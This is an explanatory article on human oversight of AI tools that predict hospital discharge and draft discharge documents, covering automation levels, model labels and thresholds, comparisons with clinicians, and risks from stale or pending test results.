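# Human Oversight of AI Discharge Recommendations and Automated Clinical Workflows

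## How a patient leaves hospital, and which steps software can take

At discharge, a hospital ends a patient's stay and passes responsibility for further care to the patient, the family, a general practitioner (GP) or another service. Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when a patient will be fit to go home and to draft the documents that go with the patient. In a few care pathways, software discharges people without a clinician reviewing the case. Human oversight here means arrangements that let a doctor, nurse or other clinician check, change or refuse what the software has produced. Without oversight, an error may send home someone who is still ill. Slow oversight can also harm patients, since someone who is well may spend days in a bed waiting for a decision.

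Most of this software uses the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's computer record of notes, results, medicines and orders. An order is an instruction in that record to do something for a patient, such as run a blood test, give a drug or discharge them. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient.

### An ordinary discharge

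If an 82-year-old woman who lives alone comes in through the emergency department with pneumonia, planning for her discharge should start when she arrives. NHS England's *Model discharge pathway*, published in July 2026, treats discharge as a core part of care from admission. The *Matron or Ward Manager Hospital Discharge Action Cards Revised*, English guidance for the nurse in charge, lists questions for every ward round, including "Why not home, why not today?"

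A doctor judges whether a patient is medically fit, meaning that she no longer needs something only a hospital can give, such as intravenous antibiotics or close observation. English hospitals use a list of such reasons to stay, called the "criteria to reside". The official statistics in *Timeliness of Acute Hospital Discharges for March 2026* measure delay from the discharge ready date, which is the start of the final period in which a patient no longer meets those criteria. According to Jonathan Shoemaker, chief executive of the software vendor ABOUT, in MedCity News' *How AI Inside Clinical Workflows Is Unlocking Patient Throughput*, software can follow a patient's vital signs, laboratory values, mobility and oxygen needs and flag hours or days ahead that she is nearly ready. As a vendor's account, this is useful for learning what such tools are meant to do, but much less useful for judging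 how well they do it.

Somebody then checks her test results. The EHR displays them and marks the abnormal ones, but a doctor has to decide whether an unfinished laboratory test is a reason to keep her in hospital. Her medicines also have to be reconciled. This means comparing the drugs she took before admission with those the hospital gave her, so that a prescriber can decide which ones she should continue, stop or start. A pharmacist often checks these decisions. Software can line up the lists and warn of drugs that interact, but the lists may omit tablets she buys herself and include ones she has stopped taking without telling anyone.

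Arranging care at home involves more people. Nurses, therapists and social workers find out how the patient manages, and she has a say in what happens. Areas in England run care transfer hubs for patients who need support after hospital, which bring together staff from health, social care, housing and the voluntary sector. Hub staff choose the discharge pathway, according to NHS England's *Acute discharge situation report*. If the patient needs a nursing facility, it must also accept her. Vendors sell tools that pull the diagnoses, medicines and equipment needs out of a long referral packet, but the clinician who receives the packet still decides whether to accept the patient.

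A ward doctor then usually writes the discharge summary, which tells the patient's next clinicians what happened in hospital and what they must do. *Transfer of Care*, a British standard from the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), divides the summary into 22 sections, six of them mandatory. It assumes that the record system can fill in much of the document, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and results, while a person adds the clinical summary, the plan and any requests to the GP. Language models can now draft those narrative parts too.

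A clinician then signs the discharge order. Sign-off is the recorded approval by which a clinician takes responsibility for a document or order. Software may have prepared the order beforehand as a pended order, which has no effect until somebody signs it.

After the doctor writes the discharge order, the patient still needs take-home medicines and transport, and staff have to clean the bed before a bed manager can give it to the next patient. Shoemaker criticizes the traditional sequence because much of the coordination begins only after that order. Software now forecasts how many patients will leave each unit on each shift, so managers can line up the next patient in advance.

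### Three different acts and five degrees of automation

Software might recommend a discharge, write the discharge summary, or carry out the discharge, and people often confuse these three tasks. A recommendation classifies a patient as fit to leave, now or soon, and changes nothing until somebody acts on it. A discharge summary can be wrong even when the discharge was right, and the harm then comes later, for instance when a GP continues a drug that the hospital had stopped. Carrying out the discharge ends the patient's monitoring and gives her bed to someone else. A system that does one of these tasks well may be unable to do the other two, and we can infer little about one task from evidence about another.

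How much the software does on its own is a separate matter. Engineers have graded levels of automation for decades. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten in 1978, but five are enough for hospital work.

| Degree of automation | What happens | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Show information | The software displays a fact or estimate and proposes nothing | A predicted discharge date on the ward's patient list |
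| Recommend | The software proposes a course of action for one patient | A prompt that a patient looks ready to leave |
| Prepare an action for signature | The software drafts an order or document that has no effect until a clinician signs | A pended discharge order, or a draft discharge summary |
| Act unless stopped | The software acts at a set time unless a clinician intervenes | An antibiotic order that ends after a fixed number of days unless a doctor renews it |
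| Act alone | The action takes effect with no clinician reviewing that case | Discharge from a skin-cancer pathway after software classes a photographed mole as harmless |

The predicted date comes from Virtua Health, a hospital group in New Jersey. In *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, Mahyoub, Dougherty and colleagues (2024) describe a model that runs once for each patient, after 18 hours as an inpatient. It puts a "Model EDD" (estimated discharge date) in a column beside the clinicians' own estimate, and the team sees both on its interdisciplinary rounds. Nothing in the record changes as a result, but showing a date is close to recommending one. Virtua built the model to cut the days that patients stay beyond a national benchmark, and a date that the whole team sees can easily become a target.

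A human is "in the loop" when nothing happens until a person acts. This covers software that shows information, recommends an action, or prepares one for signature. A human is "on the loop" when the software acts while a person watches and can step in, as under "act unless stopped". When software acts alone, no human is in the loop for the individual patient. Some people call this "on the loop" too if clinicians audit a sample of cases afterwards, but an audit comes too late for a patient who has already gone home. Automatic execution means that the output changes care before any clinician has reviewed the case. It happens whenever software acts alone, and also under "act unless stopped" if nobody looks in time.

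Long before AI, hospitals had ways of acting without a fresh medical decision. A standing order, for example, lets staff act once a patient meets criteria set in advance. Discharge has a similar arrangement. The British government's *Hospital discharge service requirements action cards for staff* include the question of whether a nurse or allied health professional can discharge a patient "without a further review if documented clinical criteria are met". This is partly a precedent for automation, since the thinking happens in advance and the action follows a rule. But a nurse applying the criteria can see if the patient in front of them is newly confused or cannot get out of the chair, while software would have only what somebody had already entered in the record.

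### Full hospitals, and the harm on either side

The demand for automation comes largely from a shortage of beds. In England, occupancy of general and acute beds averaged 92% in 2025-26, up from 87% in 2011-12, according to *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) considers 85% the level that supports patient safety. Occupancy is higher in winter. RCEM's *Delayed discharges put patients in danger, latest statistics show* (2026) put it at 93.8% for a week in February. *Highest number of flu patients creates major crisis for NHS* (2026), in the Workers Revolutionary Party's newspaper, cited NHS England figures showing 5.5% of beds free in the week to 29 November 2026. American hospitals are less full. Shoemaker cites a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* that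 put average occupancy at 75%, about 11 percentage points above its pre-pandemic level, and projected 85% for adult beds by 2032.

Patients who are well enough to leave take up a good part of the space in hospitals. The National Audit Office found that 14.2% of English hospital stays in 2025-26 involved a delayed discharge, and 3.7% involved a delay of a week or more. In April 2026 such patients used 408,350 bed days, 14.7% of the total, which NHS England estimated cost £229 million. Age UK's *The longest wait to leave* gives a much higher count, 6.75 million bed days in 2025-26 from delays of a week or more alone. The King's Fund's *Waiting to get in, waiting to get out* gives a daily average of nearly 13,000 patients, or about 4.7 million bed days a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the two reports presumably count different things.

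Staying in hospital too long is dangerous. The National Audit Office lists deconditioning (loss of strength and function from inactivity), delirium and infection among the harms, and Mahyoub and colleagues add pressure ulcers and poorer nutrition. A week of waiting in bed could leave the 82-year-old too weak to climb her own stairs, which could prevent her from going home at all.

Other patients suffer too, because a full ward cannot take anyone from the emergency department. More than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in English emergency departments in October 2026, according to figures in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (Church, 2026). An Office for National Statistics analysis, cited by the National Audit Office, suggests that people who wait 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours. This is an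 association, and people who wait longest may have been sicker to begin with.

If she is discharged too early, she may get worse alone at home for a day or two before anyone notices. On the ward, nurses measure her oxygen several times a day and a doctor is close by. A late test result may also reach the ward after she has left. This harm is harder for the hospital to see, because national statistics include bed days, but the team that discharged her may never learn that she collapsed at home or went to a different hospital. English guidance for doctors, the *Medical Staff Doctors Hospital Discharge Action Cards Revised*, says people should leave "as soon as it is possible and safe", but staff in a hospital at 94% occupancy feel more pressure to discharge patients quickly than to make sure it is safe. The King's Fund's *Delayed discharges cost to NHS rises 7.5% to £2.7bn* notes that staff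 can find the pressure to discharge dehumanising. The same staff would be reviewing the software's recommendations.

Faster software would not necessarily free beds. The National Audit Office defines a delayed discharge as one where the patient has already been assessed as well enough to leave, so telling the ward again that she is fit adds nothing. She may be waiting for something the hospital controls, such as a prescription or an ambulance, or be delayed by something outside its control, such as a care package or unsuitable housing. NHS England collects the reasons for delay only for patients who have been in hospital for seven days or more, so national data cannot show how much of the delay quicker recommendations or quicker sign-off would remove. A better reason to use prediction is that it gives earlier notice, so the people who arrange a patient's care can start before she is fit to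 leave.

### What the record leaves out

Sadel, Grant and colleagues studied those people at two German university hospitals, each with more than 1,300 beds, for their 2026 field study *Optimizing Hospital Discharge Planning*. They ran workshops with 33 discharge planning staff, interviewed two physicians and three nurses, and collected 23 questionnaires. In the workshops, staff mapped how a discharge proceeds in practice. A doctor or nurse refers the patient, or the patient asks for help. The patient must give written consent before planning can continue. Planners then read the record and talk to the patient or relatives, draw up a plan, apply to insurers, contact care providers and settle the date with everyone involved. Preparing the plan takes about six hours per patient on average.

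Much of the information staff need is missing from the record or unreliable. They have to establish how the patient lived before admission, who can help at home, whether the patient has legal capacity, and what the patient wants. Staff described hunting for telephone numbers and calling a listed relative who turned out to be a former partner. Under pressure, people type placeholders such as "1234" into the software, which a completeness check would count as data. Consent is not always recorded in the file. Needs change during the stay, especially in older patients, and rehabilitation places run short at the last minute. The procedure itself is largely unwritten and, as one participant said, "lives in our heads".

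Planners inside the hospital also received information late, sometimes learning of a discharge only the day before, with several things still to arrange. Of the eight people at one hospital who answered questions on this, six said that discharge notifications came too late, seven said that they were not told promptly when plans changed, and all eight said that they had too little time. This is a small sample from a single site, and the study recorded what staff reported without measuring any discharges, so it does not show what share of decisions depends on facts outside the record. Mahyoub and colleagues describe a similar problem at Virtua, where transport, workflow and team decisions help set the discharge date but data on them are hard to collect. A model can therefore correctly identify a patient as medically fit but wrongly predict the day she can go home.

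The German staff wanted software to alert them when a patient moved ward, died or had a change of surgery date, and when there was a change in the patient's Barthel Index, a score of how well someone manages basic daily activities. They also wanted forms that are filled in automatically and a system that blocks contradictory requests. Sadel and colleagues point out that many of these functions need only simple rules and computer systems that exchange data, not AI. Staff were also open to software that creates clinical orders automatically if all the necessary information is available and the medical justification is clear, but they reported that the information is often incomplete.

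## How software arrives at a discharge recommendation

Developers of discharge software usually start with the records of past patients. They mark when each patient left, then use a statistical method to look for patterns that tend to occur before a patient leaves. Pahlevani, Taghavi and Vanberkel (2024), in *A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges*, found 101 papers from 2002 to 2022 that predicted when patients would leave, where they would go or how many would leave. About half of the papers used machine learning.

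### From the record to a score

In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* (2024), Wei, Zhou and colleagues built a fairly typical model from the records of four Oxford hospitals with about 1,100 beds.

The researchers first turned each record into 1,152 features. A feature is a single number or category, such as the latest heart rate, the day of the week, or the number of medicines the patient took by mouth in the last 24 hours. They also counted how often staff took measurements, since doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. A model using the best 200 features worked as well as one using the full set.

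Next the team chose when to make predictions. The model ran at noon each day, when most ward rounds have finished, and made a new prediction for every patient. In principle, it should use only what the record contains at that moment. The team made an exception for diagnosis codes, which the hospital assigns at discharge, and used them as a stand-in for the doctor's working diagnosis. A live system would need someone to enter that diagnosis during the stay, so the published accuracy may be slightly too high.

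The label, the answer the model learns to predict, was "yes" if the patient left within the next 24 hours and "no" otherwise. The team trained the model on two years of data and tested it on a third year. Their method, gradient boosting, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it.

The result is a score between 0 and 1. The team adjusted the scores so that about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 do leave. To turn a score into a recommendation, somebody must also choose a threshold above which the software flags a patient.

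Researchers often report accuracy as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who left had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who stayed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Oxford model reached 0.87 for planned admissions and 0.86 for emergencies. Adding inputs improved accuracy more than changing the method did. For planned admissions, a simple regression scored 0.63 with four inputs and 0.82 with 200, and gradient boosting added only another 0.05. Accuracy was lower for patients over 80 and for those who had already stayed a long time, whose discharges often take the most planning.

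### The day a patient left and the day she was fit

All of this depends on the label, which usually records when patients left, not when they could safely have left. If the 82-year-old with pneumonia is fit on Monday but waits until Thursday for a carer, the model learns from her record that she was not ready on Monday. If the hospital sends her home too soon and she comes back two days later, it still learns that she was ready when she left. *Developing a decision support tool to predict delayed discharge from hospitals* cites research linking delay to three factors that affect the label but are not about whether the patient is well: the lack of a family carer, admission to a nursing home and the staffing of the discharge assessment team.

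A model trained this way learns a hospital's habits. It can pick out a patient who resembles those who usually leave, which is useful if her doctors have overlooked her. But if the hospital keeps all its pneumonia patients a day too long, the model will learn to recommend discharge a day late. It will also learn to recommend discharge too early if that is the hospital's habit. Its accuracy figures won't reveal either problem, because they measure how well its predictions match the hospital's own decisions.

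Some training labels are even less closely tied to whether a patient is fit to go home. Wei and colleagues counted deaths as discharges because a death also frees a bed. This makes sense for a bed manager, but it means that a high score from such a model doesn't show that a patient is fit to go home. Measures of hospital crowding were also among the model's most informative inputs, so the same patient could get a different score on a busier day.

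At Virtua Health, Mahyoub and colleagues trained their model to predict the national benchmark rather than when patients actually left. The benchmark is the geometric mean length of stay for the patient's billing group, which they sorted into five categories from one day to five or more. The inputs included age, sex, marital status, complaints and the problem list, but no vital signs, laboratory results or medicines. The "Model EDD" on the ward list is therefore an estimate of how long patients of this type usually stay. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 53% in development and 44% in use. The hospital's earlier practice of assuming three days for everyone scored about 18% in development.

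McWilliams, Lawson and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge*, used a better label than the time of departure. Their data, from Bristol and from an American database, included the time when staff declared each patient ready to leave intensive care. A patient counted as ready at that time only if she later left hospital alive without returning to intensive care. Patients typically left intensive care about eight hours after being declared ready in Bristol, and about six and a half hours after in the American data. A label based on departure would have treated those hours as "not ready".

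McWilliams and colleagues also tested a fixed checklist that another researcher had written to let nurses discharge patients. It required 15 measurements to stay within set limits for four hours. Only 6.6% of ready patients in Bristol and 1.1% in the American data met every condition. Trained models found close to 90% of ready patients but wrongly flagged 30% of the others as ready. Most of the "not ready" examples came from three to eight days before the patient was declared ready, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be on a ward round.

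Even this label depends on a doctor's judgement. Records show what happened to patients after they left, but not what would have happened if they had left two days earlier. Bishop, Javed and colleagues (2021) had only departure times for an earlier Oxford model. In *Improving patient flow during infectious disease outbreaks using machine learning*, they advise hospitals to start recording when a patient is medically ready to leave and to retrain on that. The label would then exclude time spent waiting for transport, but it would still reflect the doctor's caution or haste.

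Other mistakes in development can make a model look better than it is. Blum, Glynatsis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, reviewed nine studies and found several that used information that would not yet be available when the prediction was made. One predicted length of stay partly from how far patients could walk three days after surgery, and another used readmissions within 30 days. A third study excluded readmitted patients, for whom a discharge model's accuracy matters most. None of the nine used support at home as an input. Among the studies at low risk of bias, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83.

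### A hundred patients and one threshold

Wei and colleagues' 24-hour model had an overall sensitivity of 61.5%, which is the share of fit patients it flagged for discharge, and a specificity of 88.8%, which is the share of unfit patients it did not flag. Suppose a ward has 100 patients, of whom 20 are fit to leave. At those rates, the software would flag 12 of the 20 fit patients and 9 of the 80 unfit ones. If it discharged everyone it flagged, 9 of the 21 people sent home would still need to be in hospital.

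A specificity of 89% sounds high, but there are four unfit patients for every fit one, so a small error rate among the unfit produces almost as many wrong flags as right ones. Moving the threshold changes the balance:

| Threshold | Fit patients flagged, of 20 | Fit patients missed | Unfit patients flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| As published | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Loose | 17 | 3 | 24 |

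The middle row uses the published figures. The other two are estimates, which assume that the scores of fit and unfit patients form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the model's overall AUROC of 0.86. The example also equates leaving within 24 hours with being fit for discharge. Some of the 9 may have been well but waiting for a care package, and some of the 12 may have gone home too soon.

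Wei and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which does not account for how much harm each kind of error does. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language software in emergency departments, similarly criticizes models that predict who will be admitted because developers tune them for overall AUROC even though the two kinds of error have different consequences.

Whether a threshold does more good than harm depends on how much worse it is to send home an unfit patient than to keep a fit one for another day. If the two were equally harmful, the published threshold would do slightly more good than harm, sparing 12 patients a day in bed and harming 9. If sending home an unfit patient were ten times as harmful, the same threshold would save 12 days but do harm equivalent to 90. Even the strict threshold would save only 6 days and do harm equivalent to 20. The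 right ratio is a value judgement, and it may differ between a young man after a hernia repair and a frail woman who lives alone.

A ratio of this kind also implies a threshold. The prompts in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a test on emergency decisions, either assign a penalty of 10 to a missed emergency or tell the model to admit anyone whose chance of needing emergency care is at least 0.09. The two are equivalent if an unnecessary admission has a penalty of 1, because 1 / (1 + 10) is about 0.09. By the same reasoning, software should recommend discharge only when the chance that the patient still needs the hospital is below 9%.

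If a clinician must approve each discharge, the clinician has a chance to catch the 9 unfit patients before they leave. That makes a loose threshold easier to defend, but clinicians would have to check 41 patients to find 17 who can leave.

A hospital can also choose how many patients to flag, which then determines the threshold. Bishop and colleagues proposed ranking all patients by their score and having a clinician check the top 20%. Using data from 49,832 admissions, they trained separate models for planned and emergency patients and for each day of the stay. On the day of admission, 96% of the top-ranked planned patients and 94% of the top-ranked emergency patients left within 24 hours. For those still in hospital after seven days, the figures were 66% and 71%.

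These percentages are too high for a real ward, because the team balanced the data so that half the patients were about to leave. On a ward where one in five patients leaves each day, the same cut-off scores would give about 80% instead of 94%, and about 38% instead of 71%.

Models predict total discharges better than individual ones, because errors for individual patients partly cancel out. When Wei and colleagues added up the probabilities for all emergency patients in the four hospitals, their forecast of the day's discharges was off by 4.9% on average. Blum and colleagues also conclude that current models are more credible for hospital-wide forecasts than for bedside decisions.

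### How models compare with doctors

The most direct comparison comes from intensive care, where discharge usually means a move to an ordinary ward, not home. Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, trained a model on 17,852 admissions to the medical intensive care units of the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. The model used 26 commonly recorded features, including ventilator use, blood pressure and kidney support, and updated its prediction every hour. Its label was better than most because it counted a discharge only if the patient neither died nor returned to intensive care within 72 hours. The AUROC was 0.91 in the original data and 0.85 in a later group of 509 admissions from spring 2020.

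With a threshold of 0.90, the model flagged patients in that later group about five hours before the doctors did, and with 0.85 the lead was about nine hours. Some of this lead is probably because doctors made most of their discharge decisions at 8:30 each morning. A patient who improved at midnight had to wait for them, while the software could flag her at 1 a.m.

Wu and colleagues report that the model and the doctors agreed on 84.5% of 1,986 patient-days. Most of that agreement was about patients who plainly had to stay. The model flagged a patient as ready for discharge on 276 patient-days, and the doctors discharged the patient on only 89 of them.

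The doctors also discharged some patients whom the model had not flagged. Wu and colleagues write in their discussion section that adverse events were seven times as common in this group, but their results give a relative risk of only 2.2 at 72 hours (2.3 in the abstract), with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 4.9. It is therefore safer to say that adverse events were about twice as common, and even that estimate rests on only 30 events in the whole 2020 group. The difference suggests that the model detected real risk, but we can't tell whether another day in intensive care would have helped those patients.

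The team also read the charts to find out why doctors had kept patients whom the model had flagged as ready. In 63% of cases the patient was medically ready, and most of these patients left later the same day. Another 20% had a clinical reason to stay, such as a pending procedure, a new fever or delirium. In 9% the doctors wanted to keep watching, which the team labels the "physician comfort zone". This category includes patients with a blood sodium below 120, a dangerously low level, so some of this caution seems medically justified. The last 8% were data errors, in which the model had flagged patients who were on high-flow oxygen, continuous dialysis or drugs to maintain their blood pressure. The percentages are approximate. They come from 307 patient-days, although the paper elsewhere reports only 187 on which doctors kept a patient whom the model had flagged.

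For ordinary wards, *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (Wei, Gay and colleagues, 2025) compared a newer Oxford model with discharge dates entered by clinicians. Clinicians had entered a date for fewer than 5% of admissions. For emergency patients, these dates were the right day 21% of the time and too early 54%.

The team then sorted remaining stays into four bands of length and compared the model's predictions with the clinicians' for the same patients. For planned admissions, the model predicted the right band 57% of the time and the clinicians 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. For emergency admissions, the figures were 44% for the model and 40% for the clinicians. The clinicians were much better at identifying emergency patients who would leave within a week, while the model was much better at identifying long stays. It identified 37% of the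 patients who stayed more than two further weeks, compared with 2% for the clinicians.

Wei, Gay and their colleagues call the clinicians overly optimistic. That may be partly unfair, because the study compared the clinicians' estimates with the day the patient left. A doctor who correctly predicted that a patient would be well by Friday would still be counted as wrong if the care home had no place until the following Wednesday. The model's clearest advantage is that it produces an estimate for every patient every day, which busy clinicians did not.

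### Asking a language model

A language model can read the notes as written and answer a question about them in words, without being trained on the hospital's past discharges. It can also give reasons. But its threshold is usually implicit in how it weighs the text, and rewording the prompt can change which question it answers. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a system that combines several language models, uses one prompt to ask for a patient's disposition, meaning where the patient goes next. The prompt instructs the model to "Predict the disposition this emergency department actually recorded, not the ideal plan," which brings back the labelling problem.

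Some hospitals use language models only to prepare the information. NYU Langone's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress* describes a tool that predicts who will need a skilled nursing facility after hospital. A language model condenses the admission note into a summary of seven risk factors, including living situation and ability to manage daily tasks, and a second model makes the prediction. In a test on the records of 4,000 patients, the tool was right 88% of the time. However, only about 15% of the hospital's patients go to such facilities, so if the sample was similar, answering "no" for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time. More encouragingly, when the tool gave a high risk score, nurses who saw the summary but not the score were 13.5 times as likely to flag the patient. The hospital has not yet tested the tool in live care.

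Software that learns from clinical notes can end up repeating plans that clinicians have already written in them. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a small language model to predict next-day discharge from notes on 1,956 spine operations. The words driving its predictions included "discharge" and the abbreviation "dc". Notes from the day of surgery often include phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", so the model was partly repeating the surgeon's plan. A surgeon who then sees a matching prediction may mistake it for an independent second opinion. After the team masked these words and retrained the model, its probabilities became more realistic, but it identified fewer of the patients who left the next day.

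In the same group's *Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), older methods that count words reached an AUROC of 0.80 on 2,000 notes, while fine-tuned small language models stayed below 0.60. Those models were tiny by current standards, so we can infer little from this result about how a leading model would perform on the same notes.

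Researchers have mostly tested larger models in emergency departments, where the question is whether to admit someone. In *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department*, a language model alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on 250 patients, and combining it with conventional models raised this to 0.89. The language model leaned slightly towards admission. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* cites earlier large tests in which GPT-4 also recommended admission too often. Such a model would send few sick people home, but it would do little to relieve a full hospital. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared the urgency levels assigned by seven models, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, with those that doctors in Thessaloniki had given 39,375 patients. The best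 model matched the doctors 61.7% of the time. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, July 2026) makes the strongest case against letting language models decide alone. The paper reports no new experiment but uses other researchers' results to argue about triage, the first sorting of patients who arrive with an unexplained complaint. Its main claim is that models have enough medical knowledge but fail to react when important information is missing.

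In one study, researchers ran 1,000 simulated consultations about headache and gradually removed details from the patient's history. When only 20% of the information remained, the models flagged that a decision was not yet possible in just 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2% with a full history. In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, models identified the right condition in 94.9% of written scenarios but in fewer than 34.5% of cases when people described the problem themselves. In a third test, which covered 4,249 management decisions, 76.6% of the errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

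The same paper also includes contrary evidence. An OpenAI model outperformed attending physicians on real emergency cases at every stage the researchers measured. Sivanathan and colleagues reply that doctors had already written up those cases, and that the model was no better than the physicians at including diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. They also cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI agents that completed a structured interview before giving a diagnosis were more accurate than clinicians reading the same conversation. This result weakens the claim that the fault lies deep in how the models are trained, since better questioning seems to correct much of it.

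A patient on a ward is in some ways an easier case than a stranger with a headache, because staff have examined her for days and written down what they found. The reply about written-up cases is therefore weaker here, since discharge software would have the same kind of notes to work from. But the facts that decide whether she can go home are often missing from her notes, and a model that assumes there is no problem when none is recorded would miss them. The *PrivMeSA* prompt tries to address this by requiring the model to ask where the patient lives, who is at home to look after them and how they pay for care before it recommends anything.

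## How recommendations go out of date or rest on missing information

Software bases a discharge recommendation on the patient's record at one moment. The Oxford model runs once a day, at noon, and the one at Virtua Health runs once per stay. By the time anyone acts on the output, the patient's condition may have changed or a new result may have arrived. Stale data is information that was correct when the software read it but is no longer correct when the action happens. Other recommendations are wrong from the start because the record lacked important information.

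### A potassium result at 08:40

Suppose the 82-year-old with pneumonia has had four days of treatment. At 06:00 the software reads her record and recommends discharge. Her temperature and oxygen are normal. Her latest potassium, from 07:00 the previous morning, is 4.4 millimoles per litre, within the usual range of about 3.5 to 5.3. A nurse takes blood at 07:15, and at 08:40 the laboratory files a potassium of 6.9, which is high enough to stop her heart. At 10:00 a system permitted to act without human approval carries out the 06:00 recommendation and discharges her.

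The recommendation was reasonable at 06:00, but it was a mistake to act on it four hours later without rereading the record, which would have taken seconds. *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up* lists severe hyperkalaemia (very high potassium) among the results that need immediate action. It also cites a Sydney hospital where tests ordered on the day of discharge made up 47% of the results that staff missed. Laboratories have procedures for alerting staff to critical results, though hospitals differ in which results they count as critical. If a doctor were about to sign the order, a phone call to the ward would probably save this patient, but software would still carry out the discharge unless somebody also cancelled it.

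The risk that a recommendation goes out of date depends on how long it waits and how often changes arrive that would reverse it. If such changes arrive at random at an average rate of r per hour, a wait of t hours can be divided into n short slices, each with a chance of about 1 − rt/n that no such change arrives. The chance that none arrives during the whole wait is then about (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one such change is therefore 1 − e^(−rt).

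| Time between reading the record and acting | r = 0.01 (one change per 100 hours) | r = 0.05 (one per 20 hours) | r = 0.2 (one per 5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 4 hours | 3.9% | 18.1% | 55.1% |
| 12 hours | 11.3% | 45.1% | 90.9% |
| 24 hours | 21.3% | 69.9% | 99.2% |

These rates are illustrative, not measured. A patient who is nearly ready to go home probably belongs in the left-hand column. Even at that column's rate, if a hospital discharged 1,000 such patients on four-hour-old recommendations, about 39 recommendations would be out of date. With a fresh reading five minutes before each discharge, about one would be.

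A recommendation's age should also be measured from when its information was last known to be true, not from when the software ran. The potassium value the software used was 23 hours old at 06:00 and 27 hours old when the patient left.

The formula assumes a constant rate, which is unrealistic on a ward. Suppose r is 0.01 per hour for most of the day but 0.1 between 08:00 and 10:00, when the morning's blood results come back. The daily average is 0.0175, which gives a 6.8% chance of a relevant change in four hours. But if a recommendation is made at 06:00 and carried out at 10:00, the hourly rates add up to 0.22, and the chance is 19.7%.

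A patient's record also changes faster when the patient gets worse, because doctors order more tests. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The typical patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when clinicians first ordered tests or treatment for sepsis, and 79 by the time the patient met the formal criteria for it. Changes therefore come in clusters, mostly in the patients whom an out-of-date recommendation could harm most.

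Averaging over a whole ward causes an error in the other direction. If 90 patients have a rate of 0.01 and 10 unstable ones have a rate of 0.41, the average is 0.05, and the table gives an 18% chance of a change in four hours. Only about 12% of patients would actually have a change, because several of the changes happen to the same few patients.

Some changes are predictable. If the nurse had taken the blood at 05:45, the record would already have shown at 06:00 that a potassium result was pending.

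### Results still pending at discharge

Many test results arrive after the patient has gone home. Roy, Poon and colleagues (2005), in *Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge*, followed 2,644 consecutive patients from two academic hospitals and found that 41% left with at least one result pending. A physician judged 191 of the 2,033 late results potentially actionable, or about 7 for every 100 patients discharged. The team asked the patients' doctors about some of these results and received 105 replies. In 65 cases the doctor had not known about the result, and in 8 of those the doctor agreed that it needed urgent action. The researchers could not establish whether anyone came to harm.

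Discharge summaries often omit tests whose results are still pending. In a 2009 study by Martin Were and colleagues at Indiana University, summaries mentioned only 16% of 2,927 pending tests, according to HealthDay's *Discharge Summaries Often Lack Pending Test Results*.

Patients can be harmed when test results arrive after discharge and nobody acts on them. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (Krishnasamy, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a child who reported pain on urinating the night before a planned discharge. The night doctor ordered a urine culture, but the team that sent the child home did not know about it. The culture grew *E. coli*, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with an infection severe enough to need intensive care, but recovered fully. AHRQ PSNet's *Treatment Challenges After Discharge* describes a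 man who went home on an antibiotic for a urinary infection. Two days later a culture showed that the drug would not work against it. Nobody noticed the result until day 11, when his family brought him back with confusion and severe sepsis and the admitting nurse saw it.

In both cases the information existed, but it was unclear who was responsible for acting on it. Krishnasamy and colleagues surveyed 25 senior doctors at the child's hospital, and only three said it was always or often clear who should follow up such tests. Inpatient staff there took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as done.

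The newest study suggests that this is still a problem. Covington, Loop and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacist-led Transitions of Care Intervention to Address Infectious Disease Tests*, examined 191 patients who left a community hospital in Alabama before the results of tests for infection were final. A third needed a different prescription, usually because the drug did not match the organism or they were on no treatment. That share is much higher than Roy and colleagues found, but the Alabama study covered only infection tests and excluded cultures unlikely to matter. Bechir and Bechir (2025), in *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures*, cite a much larger series in which 11% of positive cultures became final after discharge, and only 4.2% of those were both clinically important and not yet dealt with.

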